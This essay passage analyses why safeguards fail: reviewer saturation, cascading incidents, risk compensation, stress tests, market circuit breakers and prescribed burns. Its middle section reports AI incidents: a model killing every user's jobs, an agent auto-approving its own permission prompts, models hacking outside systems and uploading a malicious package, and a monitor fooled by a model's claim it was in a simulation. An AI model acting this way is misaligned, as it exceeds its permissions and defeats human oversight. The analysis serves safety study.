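Organizations can reduce this fatigue by sending reviewers only the actions that look suspicious. But reviewers still have limited capacity, and their average workload is a poor guide to whether they will cope.

Suppose a reviewer needs five minutes per alert and must finish within 30 minutes of its arrival to prevent harm. If 48 alerts arrive over an eight-hour day, one every ten minutes, the reviewer handles them all in time and is busy half the day. Now suppose 24 of the alerts arrive at once because several agents are acting on the same wrong instruction. The other 24 arrive one every 15 minutes in the six hours after the reviewer has cleared the backlog. The reviewer is still busy half the day but finishes only 6 of the 24 linked alerts in time and handles the other 18 too late to prevent harm.

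The reviewer handles every isolated failure but misses three-quarters of the linked ones, which are the most likely to add up to a disaster. Reviewing all 24 in time would take four people, each busy only an eighth of the day. A manager who looks at average workload would probably consider three of them unnecessary, especially after a year without a burst.

Alerts may also cluster because one failure leads to another. If a coding agent misreads an error message, for example, it may edit the wrong file, which then produces more misleading errors. Yan, Roze and colleagues (2026), in *When Should a Human Take Back Control?*, represent this with a self-exciting process, which seismologists also use for aftershocks. In its simplest form, the rate of incidents at time t is

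λ(t) = μ + Σ φ(t − tᵢ).

Here μ is the rate at which incidents start by themselves, and the sum runs over all earlier incidents. An incident at time tᵢ raises the present rate by an amount φ that fades with time. If each incident sets off n others on average, and n is below 1, a chain started by one incident has 1/(1 − n) incidents on average. In the sandpile, n corresponds to the average number of further topplings that each toppling causes.

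The table applies this to the reviewer, who can handle six alerts in time. It assumes that the number each incident sets off follows a Poisson distribution, that all the alerts in a chain arrive together, and that chains don't overlap. Every row has the same total number of alerts.

| Further incidents per incident (n) | Average length of a chain | Alerts reviewed too late |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0% |
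| 0.5 | 2 | 7% |
| 0.8 | 5 | 46% |
| 0.9 | 10 | 70% |

Saturation can also lengthen the chains of incidents. Yan and colleagues assume that checking makes one incident less likely to lead to another. If careful checking keeps n at 0.5, but an overloaded reviewer lets it rise to 0.9, each incident that starts by itself leads to a chain of ten incidents on average instead of two. The longer chains then give the overloaded reviewer even more alerts to handle.

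Yan and colleagues present the self-exciting process as a hypothesis that data could refute. They tested part of it on records of coding agents and on a benchmark of multistep tasks. In both tests, a model that used earlier incidents predicted new ones better than a similar model that ignored them. The first test had only 52 incidents, with provisional labels, and the analysis was exploratory. Better prediction doesn't prove that one incident causes another, because a confusing task could cause many mistakes on its own. A reviewer would face a burst of alerts in either case, but stopping the first incident would prevent the others only if they formed a chain.

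The model also assumes that each incident's severity doesn't depend on earlier ones, and that the supervisor sees incidents promptly. If the supervisor noticed them late, more would build up before anyone could act.

People can handle a burst of linked alerts if they have enough time and help. In November 2010, an engine of a Qantas Airbus A380 exploded shortly after takeoff from Singapore and damaged many of the airplane's systems. The crew needed about 50 minutes to work through the resulting messages, more than ten times as long as the crew of Air France 447 had. But the airplane was still flyable, and by chance five pilots were on the flight deck instead of the usual three. They landed safely, and nobody on board was hurt.

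### The best-aligned model and the greatest risk

In April 2026, Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview to a limited group of organizations. In its system card, which describes the model's abilities and risks, Anthropic wrote that of all the models it had released, this one was the best aligned by almost every available measure and probably also posed the greatest alignment-related risk. To explain how both could be true, Anthropic compared the model to an experienced mountain guide, who is more careful than a novice but may put clients in greater danger because people hire experienced guides for harder climbs in more remote places.

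Anthropic gave several reasons for the greater risk. A more capable model can do more harm when it does act badly. It uses methods that are harder for an ordinary user to follow. Because it is so useful working on its own, people give it more powerful tools and watch it less.

Expected harm depends on all of these:

harm = tasks × reckless actions per task × share that nobody stops × harm per unstopped action.

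The table gives invented numbers in which the newer model is ten times less likely to act recklessly.

| | Older model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 1,000 | 4,000 |
| Reckless actions per 1,000 tasks | 10 | 1 |
| Share that nobody stops | 25% | 50% |
| Harm per unstopped action | 1 | 2 |
| Total harm | 2.5 | 4 |

Only delegating more and watching less are risk compensation, because people choose to do them in response to a more reliable model. Together they multiply the harm by eight here, which isn't enough to cancel the tenfold improvement. Total harm still rises because the newer model's abilities make each unstopped action twice as harmful. If people had delegated the same number of tasks and watched as closely as before, the newer model would have done only 0.5 units of harm. If its methods were harder to follow, people would stop a smaller share of reckless actions even when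 watching just as closely, and that drop wouldn't be risk compensation.

In its statement, Anthropic judged risk rather than measured harm. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) rated the overall risk very low but higher than for earlier models, and said people used Mythos Preview more autonomously than any of those models. Neither document gives the number of tasks or the share of reckless actions that people stopped, so outsiders can't calculate how much each factor contributed.

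Anthropic measured how often Mythos Preview acted destructively in a simulated test. The model had to finish a difficult task under time pressure and without human guidance, and the easiest way was to damage something it had no permission to touch. Anthropic reports that it took a destructive action in 0.3% of cases and gave up too easily in another 0.5%. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a summary of the system card, lists failure rates of 25.0% for Claude Opus 4.5, 8.2% for Opus 4.6 and 0.8% for Mythos Preview. The 0.8% combines both kinds of failure, so the rates for the Opus models probably also include cases in which the model only gave up.

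Anthropic recorded a few dozen significant incidents in real use within the company, nearly all with earlier versions of Mythos Preview. In one, a researcher asked the model to end a single test job, and it shut down every user's similar jobs, despite warnings to be careful. In another, an early version started a second agent and wrote a script that pressed the approval key whenever that agent asked for permission, so the permission system still worked but no person was making the decision.

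Anthropic attributes the increase in incidents mainly to wider use, and to a lesser extent to worse behavior in the early versions. Its tests before internal release missed the most worrying behavior, partly because they couldn't reproduce long sessions on computers connected to a network. The company also tested the model for misalignment for 24 hours before letting staff use it as an agent, but that was too short to expose rare problems of this kind.

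Later system cards report uneven progress. Anthropic found substantially fewer reckless and destructive actions in Claude Opus 4.8 than in Opus 4.7. In June 2026, it rated Claude Mythos 5 slightly behind Mythos Preview on alignment and said the model still sometimes acted destructively in pursuit of a user's goal. In July, Anthropic called Claude Opus 5 its most aligned model yet on its automated audit. Opus 5 tried to get around restrictions or gain illegitimate access in fewer than 0.01% of monitored responses, about the same rate as Mythos 5. Even at a rate of 0.005%, a billion responses would include 50,000 attempts.

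Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its models had broken into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The testers had told the models that they had no internet access, but a setup error had left them connected. Each run involved 10 to 34 hours of active work. In the worst incident, Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software library, and 15 systems installed it. Anthropic had seen no sign of misbehavior this severe in its checks before release. In a simulated repeat of the situation, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time. In the system card for Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from "very low" to "low", citing the uncertainty such incidents had created.

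Anthropic found that its new live monitors reliably catch such behavior, and that auto mode would have blocked two of the three incidents the company studied in detail. But another new kind of monitor, which reads a model's reasoning afterward, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because it treated as true the model's repeated statements that it was in a simulation.

One of the four incidents took place in January 2026, but the company did not find it until August because an earlier search had missed some of the records. The company then searched about 481 million records. An initial scan selected 9.2 million, and Claude reviewed those more closely. At ten minutes per record, that review would have taken one person working full time more than 750 years.

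## How can a safeguard be tested and redesigned to protect against large failures?

At a single plant, it can take most of a century to learn from accidents alone that a safeguard has doubled the rate of disasters. But each of the four mechanisms also changes something that people can measure within weeks or years.

| Mechanism | What to measure | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Limited capacity | Share of time at full correction, and the longest spell there | Either one rises while the deviation looks steady |
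| Stored load | Load added minus load removed, and further failures set off by each failure | Load grows year after year, or the second number nears 1 |
| Doubt about the intervention | The chance others give it of continuing, and what continuing costs the overseer | The chance falls or the cost keeps rising |
| Risk compensation | Exposure compared with its level before the safeguard | Exposure has grown by more than the fall in the severe hazard can offset |

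### Taking the readings

The capped overseer from the earlier model shows why saturation is worth recording. Here s² is 2, and the overseer corrects in proportion to the deviation until the correction reaches its cap.

| Cap | Time within 1 of the target | Time at full correction | Time beyond 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 68.3% | 0.3% | 1 in 137,000 |
| 2 | 67.7% | 5.4% | 1 in 7,500 |
| 1 | 58.5% | 41% | 1 in 130 |

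If wear lowers the cap on correction from 3 to 2, everyday performance hardly changes, but the time spent at full correction rises 18-fold, and so does the time spent at deviations beyond 5. An operator could notice the extra time at full correction long before the first deviation beyond 5. The length of each period at full correction also matters, because a backlog grows during one long period but can clear between several short ones.

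Stored load is harder to observe, but foresters can survey dead wood, and grid operators can compare the flow on each line with its limit. In *Quenched Amplification and Tail Shaping in Networked Systems with Memory*, Herrera-Marín (2026) studies load as an early warning in a simulated network that switches at random between good and bad conditions. Stress fades slowly in this network, so it can build up over several bad spells.

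A single bad spell is enough to show where the heavy tail comes from. Suppose a disturbance grows at rate γ during the spell, and spells end at rate λ. To grow by a factor of b, the disturbance needs a spell of length ln(b)/γ. The probability of a spell that long is

e^(−λ ln(b)/γ) = b^(−λ/γ),

which is a power law. Halving the growth rate doubles the exponent.

In the simulations, the average run stayed calm, but a few runs had very large bursts, and stored stress rose before them. Herrera-Marín added a controller that acts mildly when stored stress, or the network's capacity to amplify it, passes one threshold, and strongly when either passes a higher one. Large bursts became rarer, while the mean and median stayed much the same. The paper also proves that bursts under this controller have a maximum size, but that adds little, because its first theorem shows that every run of limited length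 has a maximum even without the controller. The simulated controller could also measure stored stress exactly, which a forester can't do.

Option prices give some idea of what traders expect of a currency peg, although the estimates for the Swiss floor disagreed widely. The cost of holding the rate was a clearer signal. Most overseers have no such market, but they can survey people instead. For example, a company could ask its staff to estimate anonymously how likely managers are to switch off an AI system that breaks a stated rule. If the policy assumes that shutdown is certain but staff put the chance at 20%, the threat of shutdown is already weak.

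Exposure is the easiest of the four to count if someone recorded it before the safeguard began. Suppose engineers believe a safeguard cut the severe hazard by 10% to 30%. Severe harm may have risen if exposure has grown by more than about 11%, and has risen on any estimate in that range if exposure has grown by more than 43%. Some of that growth might have happened without the safeguard, so a comparison group helps show how much the safeguard caused.

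None of these readings will stay honest for long if someone's bonus depends on it.

### Drills

A drill can withdraw the safeguard to test whether people can still manage without it, or overload it to see how it fails. In 2013 the US aviation regulator urged airlines to let pilots fly by hand more often, which is a mild form of withdrawal. To overload the alert reviewer described earlier, a manager could send 24 linked test alerts at once and count how many the reviewer finishes in time. If the reviewer does much worse than on isolated alerts, that is a warning, even if the yearly average looks good.

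American stock exchanges regularly rehearse the market-wide halts that stop trading after a steep fall in prices. While preparing a 2019 test of the day after the most severe kind of halt, they found that the main exchanges planned to reopen in different ways, according to the *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021). They also found that the system for distributing prices would have rejected some closing prices. The exchanges had agreed on a common reopening procedure by March 2020, when the first real halts in more than 22 years occurred. None of those halts was of the most severe kind, so only the rehearsal had exposed the faults.

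Drills carry their own risks. The Chernobyl reactor exploded during a test meant to check part of its emergency power supply. Anyone who withdraws a safeguard needs another way to stop the system, and should start with a simulator or a small part of the real system.

### Stress tests

Regulators cannot create a depression to test how banks would cope, so they simulate one in a stress test. They specify a severe recession, estimate each bank's losses, and check whether its capital would absorb them. Capital here means the owners' money, which takes losses before depositors do.

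In 2009 the US Federal Reserve tested the 19 largest American bank groups. It estimated losses of about $600 billion over two years and told ten of the banks to raise a total of $75 billion. The government promised to supply whatever they couldn't raise privately. The test helped to restore confidence, though the government's promise probably helped as much.

The European test of 2010 was far less convincing. Only seven of 91 banks failed the test, with a combined shortfall of €3.5 billion. Both large Irish banks in the test passed, but four months later Ireland needed an international rescue, largely because of its banks.

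A stress test can also become too predictable. Paul Glasserman and Gowtham Tangirala found that, for banks that took part in both the 2013 and 2014 tests, the losses the Federal Reserve projected in one year were almost perfectly correlated with those in the other. Banks that can predict a test can arrange their business to suit it. Tests can also miss important risks. Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023 after rising interest rates cut the value of its bonds. It had not yet joined the tests, but taking part would probably not have exposed the problem, because the severe scenario for 2022 kept short-term rates near zero. A reverse stress test avoids some of these problems by starting with a bank's failure and working back to what could cause it.

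### Estimating the tail from moderately large events

Engineers also need to know how often severe shocks arrive. Extreme-value methods estimate this from events that are large but not disastrous. They rely on a theorem from the 1970s, which covers a wide class of distributions. If u is a high enough threshold, the amount y by which events exceed it approximately follows

P(X > u + y, given X > u) = (1 + ξy/σ)^(−1/ξ).

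Here σ sets the scale and ξ the shape. A positive ξ gives a power law with exponent 1/ξ, the limit as ξ goes to zero is an exponential, and a negative ξ means there is a largest possible event. The analyst fits σ and ξ to the events above u and then extends the curve.

For the power law 1/x² and a threshold of 10, ξ is 0.5 and σ is 5. The formula implies that one in 100 events above 10 is also above 100. In practice, an analyst has to estimate the exponent. Even if the analyst knew that the tail was an exact power law, the 95% range from 50 events would be about 1.45 to 2.55. The chance that an event above 10 also exceeds 100 could then be from 1 in 28 to 1 in 360.

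A worse problem arises if the safeguard behaves differently above some size, because moderate events are then a poor guide to large ones. For example, the recoverable region of the runaway system with a cap of 4 ends at a deviation of 4. The system reaches that point after about 1,000 units of time on average, and about half the time it then runs away and soon passes 15. Between deviations of 1 and 2, its density falls by a factor of about 12. An analyst who extrapolated that rate would conclude that a deviation of 15 is more than 100 trillion times rarer than one of 2, and more data from below 4 would only increase the analyst's confidence in that wrong estimate.

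It is often better to estimate the tail of the shocks as they are before the safeguard acts on them, and compare that with the safeguard's capacity. After the flood of 1953, Dutch engineers used less than a century of tide records to estimate the sea level expected on the coast of Holland once in 10,000 years. The estimate was very uncertain, but the height of a storm surge doesn't depend on whether people trust the dikes, whereas the pressure on a currency peg depends on what traders think of its defense.

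### Reserve capacity

The most direct remedy for saturation is to keep some capacity free. In the saturation table, raising the cap from 2 to 3 makes deviations beyond 5 about 18 times rarer. But the system uses the extra capacity less than 5% of the time, so a manager looking for savings would probably cut it.

Bank capital is a reserve of this kind. Òscar Jordà and colleagues, in *Bank Capital Redux*, studied 17 countries since 1870. Higher capital ratios did not make a financial crisis less likely, possibly because banks raise more capital when they take more risk. But economies whose banks had more capital recovered faster after a crisis.

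Spain began requiring its banks to set aside extra money in good years as a buffer in 2000. Gabriel Jiménez and colleagues estimated that in the financial crisis, a buffer one percentage point larger raised a bank's lending to firms by about nine percentage points. The buffers were still too small for Spain's property crash, and the government needed European loans to rescue several banks in 2012.

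A reserve helps only if its owner can use it. The economist Charles Goodhart compared badly designed bank rules to a local rule that a taxi must always be waiting at the station. A traveler who arrives late finds one taxi there, but the driver refuses the fare because of the rule.

### Putting effort where the severe failures are

An overseer who can't add capacity can still use it differently. In the wildfire simulations, concentrating effort on intense fires lowered average severity. A developer with an hour a day to review 200 requests from an AI agent faces the same choice. The developer could spend 18 seconds on each request. If ten of them involve irreversible actions, such as deleting a database or sending a payment, the developer could instead spend six minutes on each of those and let software handle the rest.

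This approach lets through more of the mild failures, and some of them will turn out to be severe. It works only if the overseer can identify those early.

Limiting exposure as a safeguard improves keeps people from cancelling out all the added safety by taking on more exposure. If the safeguard halves the severe hazard per unit of exposure, letting exposure grow by 50% still cuts severe harm by a quarter. People give up the gains they would have made from more exposure, so they have a reason to resist or evade the limit.

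### Backups that fail together

A second safeguard helps much less if whatever defeats the first one also defeats the second. Suppose each of two backups fails once in 100 emergencies. If their failures were independent, both would fail once in 10,000. Now suppose that one failure in ten comes from a shared cause that disables both. The probability that both fail is then

0.1 × 0.01 + (0.9 × 0.01)² ≈ 0.0011,

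or about 1 in 925. A third backup with the same weakness would improve this only to about 1 in 1,000. At the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in 2011, one tsunami disabled all but one of the emergency diesel generators.

Safeguards can also trigger one another. A stop-loss order protects an investor by selling a stock automatically once its price falls to a chosen level. In the model of *Excitability of High-Frequency Positive Feedback* (2026), Φ(d) is the volume of such orders that a fall of d triggers, and λ is how much each unit sold lowers the price, on a logarithmic scale. If outside news alone would have caused a fall of d₀, the total fall is

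d = d₀ + λΦ(d).

A small extra piece of bad news therefore has 1/(1 − λΦ′(d)) times its direct effect, where Φ′(d) is the volume of additional orders per unit of further fall. When λΦ′ is 0.5, the fall doubles, and when it is 0.9, the fall is ten times as large. Above 1, each round of selling triggers a larger one. Each order limits one investor's loss, but many orders at similar prices can cause the crash they were meant to protect against. To keep backups independent, designers have to use different equipment, suppliers and trigger points, and give up some of the savings from standardizing.

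### Stopping the system

If correction fails, the overseer can sometimes stop the system, but only if stopping is safe. It is safe to halt a stock exchange, for example, but not an airplane in flight.

American exchanges adopted market-wide trading halts, or circuit breakers, after the crash of October 1987. Under the current rules, a 7% fall in the S&P 500 stops trading for 15 minutes, a 13% fall stops it for another 15, and a 20% fall stops it for the rest of the day.

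Finding the right trigger for halting trading took decades. In October 1997, a 4.5% fall set off the first halt. Prices fell further after trading resumed, and a second halt 24 minutes later closed the market for the day. Regulators concluded that the thresholds were too low and too close together, which may have added to the selling. The exchanges then raised the lowest trigger to 10%. In the "flash crash" of May 2010, the market fell about 9% and rebounded within minutes without reaching that trigger.

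A trading halt can also speed up the fall it is meant to interrupt. As prices near the trigger, investors who fear being unable to sell may sell early, which pushes prices closer to it. Traders call this the magnet effect. *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) compares a model market with and without a halt. With the halt, prices near the trigger are much more volatile and large falls are more likely, because few investors want to hold stocks they might not be able to sell.

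They also examined how trading in S&P 500 futures from 2013 to 2020 varied with the market's distance from the nearest trigger. Because this distance changes on ordinary days too, they didn't have to wait for actual halts. Vereckey reports in *The dark side of stock market circuit breakers* that volatility rose as the distance shrank, and rose faster close to the trigger. Markets usually become more volatile as they fall, even without a circuit breaker, so the pattern supports the model but doesn't prove that the circuit breaker caused the extra volatility.

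China is the clearest case of a failed halt. In January 2016 it introduced a halt with a first trigger of 5%, in a market with much larger everyday swings than the American one. The halt took effect on two of its first four days, and regulators then abolished it. *Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China* concludes that the halts delayed price adjustment and added to volatility. Wong, Kong and Li (2020), in *The magnet effect of circuit breakers and its interactions with price limits*, also found a magnet effect. For stocks rising toward their own daily price ceilings during the collapse, the pull of those ceilings grew six-fold on one measure as the index came within 3% of its trigger. That figure is uncertain because only a small group of stocks hit their ceilings.

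But *The cooling-off effect of price limits in the Chinese stock markets* (2018) found the opposite for daily limits on individual stocks. Trading calmed down before a stock reached its limit, especially when the price was falling. This may be because investors can still trade at the limit price, whereas a market-wide halt stops all trading.

The four American halts of March 2020 also look better than the Chinese ones. The MWCB Working Group, made up of exchanges and the financial industry's own regulator, with advisers from trading firms, found that quotes settled soon after trading resumed. It saw no sign of a magnet effect, partly because the index fell past 7% after each halt but never reached 13%. That is weak evidence, because the magnet effect concerns how prices approach a trigger. There was also little approach to study in three of the four halts, which began within six minutes of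 the market's opening, one of them after one second.

WFE, the global trade body for exchanges, has more direct evidence. Its researchers found that traders traded less aggressively just before the halts. *Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?* reports that the effect was mixed, since volatility rose immediately after trading resumed but investors bought more of the hardest-hit stocks. Chen saw no obvious sign that the market had stopped working before the halts and thought it would probably have coped without them.

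The studies suggest that a trigger far outside a market's normal swings does little harm and may help, while a tight one can make a fall worse. South Korea is testing this in 2026. Its "sidecar" suspends computerized program trading for five minutes when stock futures move by 5% and stay there for a minute. *Korea's sidecar system faces test as triggers hit record high* (Lee, 2026) reports that it had taken effect 43 times on the main market by 30 July, compared with 26 times in the crisis year of 2008. On 28 and 29 July, selling continued after the sidecar until there was a full halt. The halt on 29 July was the eighth of the year, according to *Bourse operator issues circuit breaker for KOSPI on sharp fall* (The Korea Times, 2026).

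Critics told Lee that investors rush to place orders as the trigger approaches. The economist Shin Se-don instead blamed an overheated market. The number of times the trigger has taken effect can't show which explanation is right, because a fixed trigger will take effect more often in a volatile market whether or not it adds to the volatility.

Some designs interrupt trading less abruptly. Hong Kong lets trading in a fast-moving stock continue for five minutes within a limited price range. *Price Dynamics with Circuit Breakers* finds that, in theory, halts based on volatility have weaker side effects than halts based on price. Chen recommends looking for direct signs that the market has stopped working, which would also avoid halts when prices are falling for good reason.

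### Prescribed burning

Foresters deliberately allow small failures when they light controlled fires to remove fuel. Kimberley Davis and colleagues (2024) pooled studies of western American conifer forests where a wildfire later reached treated land. Controlled burning, alone or after thinning, reduced wildfire severity by 62 to 72% compared with untreated land. The benefit fell by more than half when the wildfire came more than ten years after treatment, so foresters have to keep burning. Thinning without burning worked less well because it leaves dead wood on the ground.

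Prescribed burning also carries a small risk of very large failures. The US Forest Service carries out about 4,500 burns a year and says that 99.84% go as planned, so about seven don't. Most of those do little damage. But in 2022, escaped burns in New Mexico grew into the largest wildfire in the state's history, and that year Congress set aside nearly $4 billion to compensate the victims. If one such escape happened every decade, it would add about $90,000 to the average cost of a burn. Smoke also harms people's health, and few days are dry enough to burn but calm enough to burn safely.

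Where to release load matters as much as how often. In *Controlling self-organized criticality in sandpile models*, the controller simulates adding a grain to each site in a protected area. If the resulting avalanche would reach a threshold size, the controller topples that site early. With a threshold of four sites, it intervened 0.32 times per time step. Raising the threshold to eight reduced this to 0.12 but prevented fewer large avalanches. Toppling full sites at random did much worse than either.

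### How many small failures to allow

Noël and colleagues used their sandpile model to calculate the best rate of small failures. Suppose a manager chooses the share of dropped grains that start a cascade. The manager gains 1 unit for each grain that causes no cascade and loses c × s^α for each cascade of s topplings. If α is above 1, the loss grows faster than the size of the cascade.

The table uses their approximate formula for cascade sizes, with c = 0.01, α = 1.3 and a 5% chance that a moving grain disappears. All amounts are averages per drop.

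| Share of drops that start a cascade | 5% | 24% | 50% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gain from quiet drops | 0.95 | 0.76 | 0.50 | 0.01 |
| Loss from cascades | 1.04 | 0.41 | 0.27 | 0.18 |
| Net gain | −0.09 | 0.35 | 0.23 | −0.17 |

The manager does best by letting about 24% of grains start a cascade. Allowing only 5% gives many more quiet days, but the losses from rare, enormous cascades outweigh that gain. Starting a cascade with almost every grain avoids those enormous cascades but leaves hardly any quiet days.

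The best share depends heavily on how harm grows with cascade size. If α is 1, the manager can't change the average loss, so it is best to allow as few cascades as possible. Raising α from 1.3 to 1.5 moves the best share from 24% to about 60%, and at 1.5 the manager loses money on average even with the best share. In another example, each toppling costs 0.03 up to a cascade size of 1,000 and 0.5 beyond it, and the best share is 37.5%.

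Few real managers know α this precisely, so nobody should apply these percentages to a forest or a power grid. Even in the model, the method is limited because the share can't exceed 100%. If load drains away slowly and large cascades are very damaging, allowing small failures won't make the system safe, and the manager needs another way to remove load.

### When tolerating small failures is wrong

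The argument for allowing small failures is that they release load. When they don't, as with the badly welded part, allowing more of them only adds harm. Some small failures even make large ones more likely, as when AI models that had learned to cheat on minor tasks began to deceive and sabotage.

People can also learn from small failures, as engineers in the simulated power grid did when blackouts revealed which lines were weak. But there are often less harmful ways to learn. When pilots report near misses, other crews learn from them without anyone getting hurt. People learn nothing from allowing a failure if it repeats a lesson everyone already knows or if nobody investigates it.

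A failure that is small compared with a catastrophe can still be serious. A hospital shouldn't let a few patients receive the wrong drug to keep its nurses alert, even if that would prevent a larger accident later. It can plant harmless test errors in the ordering system instead. Tolerated failures also often harm different people from the ones they protect. A prescribed burn may save a town, but its smoke may send someone in the next valley to the hospital, so the people who benefit from the burn should at least warn and compensate those it harms.
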